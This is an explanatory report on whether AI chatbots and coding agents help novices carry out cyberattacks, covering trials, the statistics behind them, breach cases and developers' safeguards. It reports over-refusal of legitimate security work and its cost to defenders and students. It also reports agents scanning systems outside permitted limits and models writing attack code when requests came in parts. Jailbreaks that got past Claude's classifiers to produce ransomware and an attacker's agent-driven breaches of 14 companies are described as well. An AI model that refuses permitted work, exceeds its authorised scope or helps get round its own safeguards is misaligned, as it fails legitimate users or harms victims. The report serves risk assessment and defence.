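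The accounts of the teenagers' cases are also mostly allegations. Japan's family courts, which handle most crimes by minors, hold hearings in private, so the public may never learn what a judge concluded about the chatbot's role. The Kawasaki man, an adult, had a public trial, but he admitted the charges, so nobody had much reason to contest his claim that he had depended on AI.

These cases can't show how often novices succeed either, because they include only people who were caught. Police discovered the Kawasaki man's malware after arresting him over a SIM card, and they came across the Kaikatsu suspect while investigating another group of minors. The Kaikatsu suspect had also announced his attack in advance and reported its progress live on social media. More careful attackers may have escaped notice. Many novices who gave up when a chatbot refused or its code didn't run may also have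 gone unnoticed, since they had no victims to report them.

Japanese police received 222 reports of ransomware attacks in 2024 and 226 in 2025, so there was no sign of a surge caused by novices with chatbots. This is only a rough check, because the figures exclude unreported attacks and end before the coding agents of 2026. The National Police Agency thinks people without advanced technical skills can now carry out ransomware attacks, but it attributes this to their being able to rent the ransomware.

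## Trials of novices with and without AI

Trials can measure how often novices with a chatbot fail and how far similar people get without one, which court records and company reports can't show. Two teams have run such trials of hacking with AI models from 2025, and found modest or uncertain gains for novices. Four weeks after publishing its trial, one of the teams reported that a coding agent could do all the same tasks with very little human help.

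### Why uplift needs a control group

Some novices who break into a test computer with a chatbot's help might have managed it with a search engine. The control group, which works without AI, should therefore have conventional tools such as a search engine. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the same baseline. If 38 out of 100 novices succeed with the chatbot and 20 out of 100 similar novices succeed without AI, the uplift is 18 percentage points, but it would be zero if 38 succeeded in each group.

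The two groups also need to be alike in other ways, which researchers usually achieve by assigning people to them at random. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that in a hacking competition run by the company Hack The Box, experienced teams did better with AI agents than without, while less skilled teams did worse. But nobody assigned the 120 teams that used agents or the 958 that didn't, so the agents may have hindered beginners, or the weakest beginners may have been the most eager to use them.

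Researchers can't reasonably have a control group buy stolen passwords or rent ransomware, so these trials compare novices who use AI with novices who do the work themselves without it. As a result, the trials probably overstate how much AI helps a novice who is willing to pay other criminals.

### RAND's trial of 2025 chatbots

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial that RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, ran for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted hacking challenges. Some were novices, and others had technical backgrounds, a few of them in cybersecurity. Half of the participants could use AI models as chatbots, and the other half could not use AI. The models were among the best of 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5,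 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The challenges included three complete attack chains. On the easiest one, the share of novices who finished was 18 percentage points higher with AI than without. For technical participants, the difference was 5 points. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI, although participants had eight hours to work on them. Aguirre and colleagues report that the differences in completion were generally not statistically significant, so chance differences between the people in each group could plausibly explain them.

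AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" and think that AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to keep going, or both. RAND's result gives some support to Tenable's earlier suggestion that DeepSeek R1 could teach a beginner the main ideas. But a novice who gets started more easily may still get stuck before completing an attack, which an extortionist must do to make money.

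Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either. They are also harder to interpret than the completion rates, because they leave out everyone who failed. If AI enables some weaker participants to finish, they will probably be slow and lower the AI group's average speed, so the real time saving could be larger. With few finishers, one or two unusually quick people could also account for most of the difference.

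Half of the participants with AI (about 39 people in a group of 78) had a model refuse at least one request, and 40% of those people (about 16) needed three or more follow-ups. RAND says the refusals made participants less efficient, so the trial measured the combined effect of the models and their safeguards. The share of people who meet a refusal can be much higher than the share of requests refused, which is what refusal benchmarks measure. For example, if a model refused 1.4% of requests, about half of the people who sent it 50 requests would meet at least one refusal.

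### How an 18-point gain can be insignificant

A gain of 18 points sounds large. Whether a trial can distinguish it from luck depends mainly on how many people took part. If two groups of *n* people have success rates *p₁* and *p₂*, an approximate 95% interval for the true difference is:

*(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]*

If researchers repeated a trial many times and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. If a trial's interval includes zero, its result is compatible with AI making no difference.

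Suppose each group has 25 novices, and 20% succeed without AI (5 people) and 38% with it (9 or 10 people). The standard error of the 18-point difference is about 0.126, so the margin of error is about 25 points and the interval runs from −7 to +43 points. AI might have made novices slightly worse or tripled their success rate. The table shows how the interval narrows with larger groups if the success rates stay the same.

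| Novices in each group | 95% interval for an 18-point gain |
| --- | --- |
| 25 | −7 to +43 points |
| 39 | −2 to +38 points |
| 50 | +1 to +35 points |
| 100 | +6 to +30 points |

If RAND's 157 participants were split equally by both skill and access to AI, each group would have about 39 people. With these success rates, a trial would need about 96 novices in each group, more people in total than RAND recruited, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of this size. A trial with 25 in each group would fail to detect the gain about 70% of the time.

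So RAND's result is weak evidence that chatbots didn't help novices with the easiest attack. Its best estimate is that chatbots helped 18 more novices in every hundred succeed, which would matter a great deal. The result is equally weak evidence that novices gain more than technical people do. If the estimates for both groups had the margin of error in the 25-person example, the interval for the 13-point difference between their gains would run from about −22 to +48 points.

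The results for the harder chains are more informative. When almost everyone in both groups fails, there are too few successes to measure relative gains well, but the trial still gives an upper limit on the success rate with AI. If none of 40 people finishes a task, for example, the true success rate for people like them is probably below about 7%. RAND's finding that nearly everyone failed is therefore good evidence that the chatbots of 2025 couldn't get most people through a difficult attack in a working day. It is weaker evidence about what a determined novice could do in several weeks.

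A biology trial from the same period had a similar result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices, found that 5.2% of those with AI completed a set of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The difference seems to be four people versus five. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. A null result like this can quickly become outdated if the cause was the quality of the models rather than something about novices.

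### Getting one step further

A trial can also measure how far people get, which shows progress among those who never finish. *Script Kiddie Uplift* (Che, Poveda and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with eight tasks that a low-skilled attacker might realistically attempt. The tasks covered five of the stages in a standard industry list of attack steps, and experts checked that each step was feasible. In one part of the study, ten models from four families wrote code for the tasks. They rarely refused when the work came in parts, even though they recognised the safety concerns in a separate test. Most wrote functionally complete code, and the code from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini was the closest to being ready to use.

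That is a better result than Tenable got from R1 a few months earlier, but novices still have to be able to use the code. Che and colleagues tested this by having 38 novices make 101 attempts at the tasks, some with AI-written code and some with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 1.71. The gain is statistically significant, but the wide interval leaves its size uncertain.

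In a second analysis, the researchers estimated the effect for each of the eight tasks separately and then combined the estimates. The result was 0.59, which is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than a randomly chosen person without it. A result of 0.5 would mean no difference, and the interval of 0.46 to 0.72 includes that value, so the result wasn't significant. Che and colleagues attribute this to having only eight tasks, which is reasonable. The group with the code completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. If AI made no difference and each task were a coin toss, a split at least that lopsided would happen about 7% of the time, which is suggestive but above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

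Together, the two analyses make it likely that the code helped, but how much it helped is very uncertain. The 101 attempts also provide less evidence than attempts by 101 different people would, because each participant made two or three, and a talented one would do well repeatedly.

Che and colleagues also report that weaker participants gained more. Among people who did tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers on average. Aguirre and colleagues mention a similar pattern, which they call "skill-levelling". Some of the weaker participants' extra gain could be regression to the mean. Someone who does badly on one task, partly through bad luck, will tend to do better on the next with or without help, so people selected for low scores can seem to benefit more than they do.

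If AI helps mainly at the beginning of an attack, a gain of nearly one step is compatible with RAND's finding that almost nobody finished the harder attacks. For example, if a novice has a 60% chance of getting through each step of a six-step attack and stops at the first failure, the novice completes 1.43 steps on average and has a 0.6⁶, or about 5%, chance of finishing. If a chatbot raises the chance of getting through the first step to 90% but doesn't help with the others, the average rises by 0.7 of a step, to 2.15, while the chance of finishing rises only to 7%.

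These numbers are invented, but they show why help with one step of a long attack does little to improve the chance of finishing it. If AI raised the chance of success at every step to 90%, the chance of finishing would be about 53%. A tool that can work through the whole sequence could therefore make far more difference than one that only helps people get started.

### From chatbot to coding agent

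Tenable's researchers had to run R1's code and report the errors to it. A coding agent does both itself, so a novice has fewer chances to make a mistake.

RAND tested an AI agent on its own challenges in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The agent, Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and they stepped in only when a process got stuck. The agent solved even the challenges that had defeated almost every participant in the trial, including people with a technical background who had eight hours and a chatbot.

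RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026 and the retest on 25 June. The trial probably measured the chatbots of 2025 accurately, but better tools were on general sale by the time it was published, so it offers very little reassurance about what a novice could do with them. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code now has broad access to attacks that were out of reach for non-experts in 2025. They expect unskilled novices to be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already. Script kiddies used to need more skilled programmers to write the code that exploited even publicly known flaws, but an agent can now write and run that code on demand.

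No novices took part in the retest, however, so the claim about them is an inference from how little the researchers had to do. That inference is more convincing than one from Tenable's test, in which experts repaired the code themselves. But RAND's researchers set up the agent, knew that each challenge had a solution, and could tell when a process had stalled. A beginner might struggle with some of this, although Sperisen and colleagues point out that chatbots can help people install the agent.

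RAND's retest used both newer models and an agent, so it can't show which mattered more. The improvement might have been smaller if participants had used the new models as ordinary chatbots, or if the agent had run on an older model. This distinction hardly matters for assessing the risk of attacks in 2026, since a novice can get both together.

A flaw in the setup may have made some results look slightly better than they should. At least one run didn't start from an untouched system, and the researchers saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had already made there. They treat this as a finding about real attacks, because a company that only partly cleans up after one intruder could make things easier for the next. The flaw can't explain how the first agent got in, and the costs are so low that doubling them would change little.

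People who use coding agents for legitimate work still benefit from knowing the subject. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject better. RAND's challenges largely removed this advantage, because the researchers had already decided what to attack and what counted as success. A real attacker has to choose a target and recognise what is worth stealing, unless the agent does that too.

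This may help explain why newcomers on the criminal forums that Hughes and colleagues studied were still complaining in July 2026 that they couldn't get anything useful out of Claude. They wanted a profitable attack, which is harder to specify than a test challenge. Some may also have met refusals or never used the coding agent. The complaints don't disprove RAND's finding, but they suggest that a typical novice doesn't yet get as much from an agent as it can do in a test.

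### What happens when experienced people use an agent

A later trial did give people a coding agent, though its participants already had some experience. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people for a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a network to find its weaknesses. They paired participants who had similar experience, then randomly chose one person in each pair to use Claude Code, running a DeepSeek model. The others couldn't use any AI based on language models. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical test network.

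The people with AI found an average of 15.3 security problems, compared with 5.6 for those without it. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI found more problems and earned a higher severity score. All 40 participants got into the outermost part of the network, but 65% of those with AI went on to find problems in the internal network, compared with 15% of those without.

Yu and colleagues' groups were even smaller than those in the 25-person illustration, but their results were clearly significant. Applying the same formula to the 50-point difference in reaching the internal network, and ignoring the pairing, gives an interval from about 24 to 76 points. Very large gains are easy to detect even in trials too small to detect moderate ones reliably. If 2025 chatbots had helped RAND's novices as much as the agent helped these testers, RAND would probably have detected the effect.

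Expertise still mattered, and the highest score went to someone working without AI. When the researchers ran the agent alone on the same network, it found 22 problems, more than the average person with AI, but didn't get into the internal network. Yu and colleagues conclude that people and AI together got further than either did alone. This is reasonable, but they report only one run of the agent alone, and 7 of the 20 people who had AI didn't reach the internal network either.

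The agent therefore did less well by itself than RAND's. This may be because a penetration test doesn't tell the attacker what to look for, whereas RAND's challenges had a definite goal. The models also differed. A novice using Yu and colleagues' agent would presumably have performed between the level of the agent alone and that of the experienced testers, but nobody has tested this.

A novice might also have less control over what the agent attacks. Of the 20 participants with AI, 15 attacked or scanned something outside the permitted area at least once, compared with 2 of those without AI. Four people accounted for most of the 505 incidents in the AI group. The participants had testing experience and the researchers had told them to stay within limits, so a beginner without such instructions could easily hit systems unintentionally.

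### Networks that nobody defends

All these studies used test systems that nobody was defending. In a real company, security software may block an intruder, or staff may notice something odd and disconnect a computer. Sperisen and colleagues say that AI may also be helping defenders, which tests like theirs leave out. They recommend adding people who actively defend the network, but this makes a test much more expensive, and the result then depends on the defenders' skill.

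AISI's simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges, have had the same limitation, and AISI notes that a model faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. In AISI's earlier ranges, the model also started with access to the network, as Kimi K3 did, so it did not have to break in, which novices find difficult.

Models have nevertheless improved quickly on these ranges. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never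 solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

These results weaken the objection that agents can only solve easy puzzles. They don't show what a novice could do with the public versions, because AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9 adds that nobody was watching the network and that a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

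An equally capable open-weight model would remove the first of these obstacles. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), an essay on Schneier's website, argues that people will pass such models around like script kiddies' tools, with no guardrails. Its claim that they are already as good as the leading companies' models is too strong, because AISI found that open-weight models had lagged 6 to 10 months behind in its 2025 hacking tests. The gap later narrowed, but AISI warned that open-weight models might not repeat the most recent advances. Even a lag of several months gives companies little time to fix the flaws that the newest models can find.

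### A low-skilled attacker with real victims

Some evidence about real targets comes from one attacker's logs. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that OALABS, a malware research group, obtained logs of more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The attacker had run the agents on a server he had broken into, and the server's owner found the files and passed them on. The logs record intrusions at at least 14 companies.

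OALABS's judgement of the attacker's skill is easier to trust than Anthropic's account of the ransomware seller, because OALABS could read what the attacker typed. His instructions were often vague, and Claude found the weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them, checked that it had got in and collected the data. He also made elementary mistakes, such as asking Claude to edit a CV with his full name on it. Claude blocked only nine of his requests because they broke its rules, and Codex blocked one. Most of the blocked requests were about how to make money from the stolen data.

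The case partly answers the objection about undefended test systems, since these companies were real, though they may have been easy targets. It can't measure uplift, because there is no record of what the man could have done without AI. He had some ability of his own, since he had somehow got into the server and collected several stolen copies of other people's Claude installations. The case came to light only because someone found his files, so it doesn't show how many similar attackers fail.

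Nothing in the logs confirms that he made any money. RAND's challenges also stop before that stage, because a participant who breaks into a test computer has no victim to extort. RAND asked participants to get into systems and take control of them, not to write keyloggers or ransomware. For most novices, getting in and taking control is the larger obstacle, since they can already buy or rent the malware. An agent that can write working code to exploit a flaw could probably also write a basic keylogger. None of these trials tested whether a novice could use an agent to install ransomware on a defended network, keep the key safe and collect a payment.

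## What developers do to prevent it

Anthropic banned the ransomware seller it found in 2025, but only after Claude had helped write the ransomware. Developers combine bans with other safeguards because each one misses some malicious requests. The model can refuse, a classifier can block the conversation, the service can pass the request to a weaker model, and investigators can close the account later. Developers also loosen some limits for security professionals who prove who they are. Anthropic described these safeguards in detail in 2026, but most of its figures come from its own tests, and they don't measure how well OpenAI's or Google's safeguards work.

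### Refusal training

Refusal training acts before any code exists, so it can stop a novice who openly asks for a keylogger. It works less well against someone who lies about the purpose, though refusals may still slow that person down, as they did in RAND's trial.

Anthropic measures refusals by sending 122 requests to its coding agent, Claude Code, ten times each. Half are malicious, such as requests for malware or for software that monitors people without their consent. The other half are permitted security tasks, such as testing a website for weaknesses. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model refused 92.37% of the malicious requests, up from 76.60% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. But it helped with 91.55% of the permitted tasks, down from 97.33%.

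Sonnet 5 complied with a malicious request in about 47 of 610 runs, compared with 143 for Sonnet 4.6. It failed to help with a permitted task in about 52 of 610 runs, compared with 16 for Sonnet 4.6. This 6-percentage-point increase in over-refusal could come from just four tasks that Sonnet 5 consistently refused and Sonnet 4.6 had helped with, because each request makes up 1.6% of its half of the test.

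Anthropic has since revised the test. The table adds results from two of Anthropic's *System Cards* (2026), one for Opus 5, published in July, and one for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Each cell gives the share of malicious requests refused, then the share of permitted tasks the model helped with.

| Model | June | July | September |
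| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 76.6% / 97.3% | – | – |
| Sonnet 5 | 92.4% / 91.6% | 92.4% / 91.6% | 90.7% / 96.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 95.2% / 94.8% | 89.4% / 99.8% | – |
| Opus 5 | – | 89.0% / 99.8% | 83.6% / 99.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.3% / 99.6% | 90.3% / 99.6% | 90.7% / 99.0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | – | 90.3% / 98.4% |

Opus 4.8 looks more cautious in June than in July, although it was the same model, so comparisons within a column are more reliable than comparisons across columns. Sonnet 5 over-refused much less on the September version of the test. Anthropic didn't publish a September score for Sonnet 4.6, so we don't know how much of the gap between the two models would remain. Mythos 5 refused about as many malicious requests as Sonnet 5 and helped with more of the permitted ones, which suggests that a model can become safer without becoming less useful.

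### Classifiers

Anthropic ran that test without its classifiers, which would probably have blocked some of the malicious requests that the models accepted. Opus 5 and the Fable models have two stages of screening. A detector called a probe reads the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a conversation, and picks out conversations that seem to involve hacking. A separate language model then examines those conversations, and the service uses both results to decide whether to block them. Anthropic trained these classifiers partly on attacks generated by its own automated tools, so they may catch a malicious request even when a lie has gotten the chatbot to accept it.

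When Anthropic re-released Fable 5 in mid-2026, it published a list of what the classifiers should block. They should always block attempts to write, improve or debug malware, including ransomware and spyware. They should allow general education about security and the analysis of existing malware to find out how it works. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because an analyst and a criminal may both paste in the same broken program and ask what it does.

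Sonnet 5 scored zero on three of Anthropic's hacking tests with its normal safeguards on, but it reproduced 52.7% of the known software flaws in one of those tests with the safeguards off. The purpose of the requests in such tests is fairly clear, though, and real attackers often aren't open about theirs.

Attempts to defeat the safeguards provide better evidence. The testing company 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying to make ransomware with Opus 4.8 running behind Fable's safeguards and failed, according to SC Media. Another company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 100 hours on Opus 5 and completed one of the hacking tasks set for the test. But in August 2026 an engineer with 16 years' experience made working ransomware with Claude's help in about eight hours, compared with an estimated 40 without it, according to Varonis' *Prompt Parkour* (2026).

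Developers can update a classifier when they learn of a new jailbreak. One jailbreak of Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls on the model. Anthropic's new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). This is good evidence that the company fixed a known problem, but weak evidence that the classifier would stop jailbreaks the company hasn't seen.

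Anthropic has also drafted a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. The rating depends partly on how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, and a jailbreak that adds nothing gets the lowest rating. A jailbreak that produced only a basic keylogger would probably score low, since anyone can already buy a better keylogger. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but developers may not fix the jailbreaks most useful to novices first.

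### Why most flagged users are innocent

Even a very accurate classifier makes mostly false accusations if few people are looking for malware. Suppose that 100 of every million conversations seek malware, and that a classifier catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It finds 99 malicious conversations and flags 9,999 innocent ones. The share of flags that are correct is:

*99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%*

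Catching every malicious conversation would add only one correct flag. Reducing the false-flag rate to 0.1% would help far more, by preventing about 9,000 false flags. But the simplest way to do that is to require stronger evidence before flagging a conversation, which would make the classifier miss more malicious ones.

These numbers are invented, and developers don't publish the real share of users who want malware. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, or fewer than 50,000 in every million, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The figure also covers other subjects, such as biology, but unless forbidden requests are far more common than in the example, most of the people affected were doing nothing wrong. Anthropic knowingly accepted this when it gave Fable 5 a wider "safety margin" than earlier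 models, so that a request had to look clearly safe to get through.

Developers can reduce false accusations by running a second check on flagged conversations. Suppose the second check examines the 10,098 flagged conversations and confirms 95% of the malicious ones but only 1% of the innocent ones. About 94 malicious conversations and 100 innocent ones would remain flagged, so nearly half of the remaining flags would be correct, but five more malicious conversations would be missed. The second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both flag conversations for containing the word "keylogger", the second will confirm many of the first one's errors.

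An account's history is another useful signal. If each of an innocent user's conversations has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, only about one such user in 1,000 will collect three or more flags in 20 conversations. But a student taking a course on malware may ask about it every week, so that student's false flags won't be independent. The student could then look more suspicious than a criminal who asked for ransomware once.

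### Handing requests to a weaker model

In the example above, a developer that closed every flagged account would lose about 100 innocent customers for each malicious one, so it makes sense to respond to a single flag in a way that does little harm if the flag is wrong. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, the less capable Opus 4.8 can answer it instead. *Behold Mythos!* reports that users see a message when this happens, and that Fable 5 can also refuse.

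Anthropic's classifiers consistently flagged Fable 5.1 in its hacking tests. Flagging limits attackers to what Opus 4.8 will provide, though innocent users still get an answer, often a good one. The company therefore concluded that the public version was no more useful for hacking than Opus 4.8.

The hand-off limits access to the newest hacking abilities but does much less to prevent simple malware. Opus 4.8 could presumably write a keylogger or basic ransomware if it agreed to, since much older models have done so, and its own refusal training and classifiers have to prevent that. The hand-off also doesn't happen when the classifiers fail to flag a malicious request.

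### Monitoring and bans

Monitoring can reveal a pattern that no single conversation shows. Someone who asks about encryption one day and ransom payments another may have an innocent reason for each question, but an investigator who sees both can compare them. To make this easier, Anthropic keeps business customers' data from its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days, according to *Behold Mythos!*. The drawback is that honest customers may not want another company to store their confidential code.

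Bans come too late to stop someone who has already copied the code. A banned user can also open another account, switch to a different company's model, or buy a stolen account on a criminal forum. Stolen accounts are especially awkward for investigators because the criminal's requests are mixed with the owner's normal work, and closing the account punishes the owner too. Bans probably work best against people who need the model's help for a long time, such as a ransomware seller who can't fix the product alone.

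### The cost to defenders and students

Over-refusal can do damage when a company is under attack. Staff may need to know quickly what a strange program does and which computers it has reached, and if a chatbot refuses to help, the attacker has more time. Criminals can switch to another model if one refuses, while a company's security staff may only have permission to use one or two.

Security researchers complained soon after Fable 5's release that it blocked routine work such as analysing code, according to *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French site Developpez.com. The article attributes the blocking to keyword filters. Anthropic instead describes a probe and a trained classifier, though these can also block harmless requests.

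Students may be worse off than professionals because they have no track record or employer to vouch for them, and they often learn by asking how attacks work. If mainstream chatbots keep refusing, some students may move to services with fewer safeguards, where a developer is less likely to notice the few who mean harm. Training models to give partial, safe answers, as OpenAI has done since GPT-5, should help students who want an explanation more than those who need to run a malware sample in a lab exercise.

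Anthropic has been trying to reduce these false alarms. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5, although Fable 5.1 blocked more than Opus 5. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that early testing of Fable 5.2, released in November, showed a 55% drop in blocked requests, and that Anthropic says the model is at least as well protected as its predecessor. Both claims can be true if most of the earlier blocks were mistakes. But the 55% figure alone can't show this, because a classifier that missed more attacks would also block fewer requests.

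### Looser limits for verified professionals

Another way to reduce over-refusal is to find out who is asking. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company expanded in October 2026, has three levels of access:

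| Level | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws |
| Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, developing attack tools |
| Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |

An individual applicant needs a paid account and government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and must describe the security work they do. Anthropic aims to decide these applications in two days. The Red Team level requires much more evidence, such as professional certificates or published research, and Anthropic reviews applications for the highest level with the US government. Even approved users may not use Claude for extortion or the mass destruction of data, and they may still be blocked by mistake.

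The programme should help working professionals most. A student can apply as an individual, but a beginner may have little security work to describe, and nobody can join on a free account. Verification would probably deter most novice attackers because they would have to give Anthropic their real names.

Vetting can't rule out that a professional will turn to crime, or that a criminal will take over a professional's account. A stolen account with looser limits would be worth more than an ordinary one. That may be why Anthropic requires participating organisations to protect their accounts with multi-factor authentication and to replace, at least every seven days, the keys their software uses to reach Claude. Anthropic also normally requires participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse.

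### Why open-weight models escape most of this

Most of these safeguards require the developer to run the model. A downloaded open-weight model keeps only its refusal training, which users can remove.

Novices who can't run a large model at home need a company to host it. The host can add its own classifiers and monitoring, but novices can look for a host that doesn't check how its customers use the model.

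In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking by six to seven months. If that is right, the best open-weight models in October could do roughly what the best closed models could do in March or April. The agent that solved all of RAND's challenges ran on models that Anthropic had released in February. Open-weight models may therefore already be capable of similar attacks, although an average gap across benchmarks may not hold for RAND's challenges.

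If the gap stays the same, safeguards on a new closed model can keep its hacking abilities from the public for about half a year at most. That time is useful if defenders find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools, which is a good argument for giving verified defenders early access. It is much less useful if companies take longer than that to install the fixes.

Open-weight models can already write simple malware. In 2026, Check Point got a fully working ransomware program from one of them, DeepSeek V4. Stricter safeguards on Claude or ChatGPT can still inconvenience novices who know only the mainstream chatbots, but they can't stop people who have downloaded an open-weight model from using it to write malware.

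### Defences that work whoever wrote the malware

AI-written malware still has to get onto a victim's computer and do something harmful there, so ordinary defences work against it too. Varonis recommends measures such as prompt patching, multi-factor authentication, continuous monitoring and tight limits on who can access what. The company sells security services, but this advice is conventional and doesn't depend on buying its products. Backups are just as important against ransomware.

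**Backups** let a victim restore encrypted files without paying. At least one copy should be out of an attacker's reach, such as on a drive that the owner unplugs after each use, because ransomware is often designed to destroy backups too. It also helps to test that the files can be restored. Backups are particularly useful against badly made ransomware, because its author may have lost the decryption key or never saved it, in which case paying wouldn't recover anything. They don't help if the attacker has copied private data and threatens to publish it.

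Patching means installing updates that fix known flaws. It matters more now that coding agents can write programs to exploit those flaws on demand, because attackers may need less time to use a flaw after it becomes public. Automatic updates are the easiest solution for most home users. Companies often have to test updates first, and they need an accurate list of their computers so they don't overlook an old one. Patching won't stop someone who logs in with a stolen password.

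**Multi-factor authentication** requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone or a physical security key, so a criminal who has recorded a password with a keylogger can't log in with it alone. Security keys are safer than codes because an attacker can trick someone into typing a code on a fake website and use it immediately, while a security key won't work on the wrong site. Neither gives full protection once malware is running on the computer, because the malware may be able to take over a session after the owner has logged in.

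**Endpoint detection** software watches what programs do on each computer. It can stop a program that starts encrypting thousands of files, even if nobody has seen it before, which is useful when chatbots make it easy to produce new versions of malware. Unit 42 reported that its parent company's products needed no new methods to block the AI-linked malware they encountered, though that is a vendor's account of its own products. Legitimate backup programs also encrypt many files, so the software will raise some false alarms. A company needs someone who can investigate alarms quickly, including at night and at weekends.
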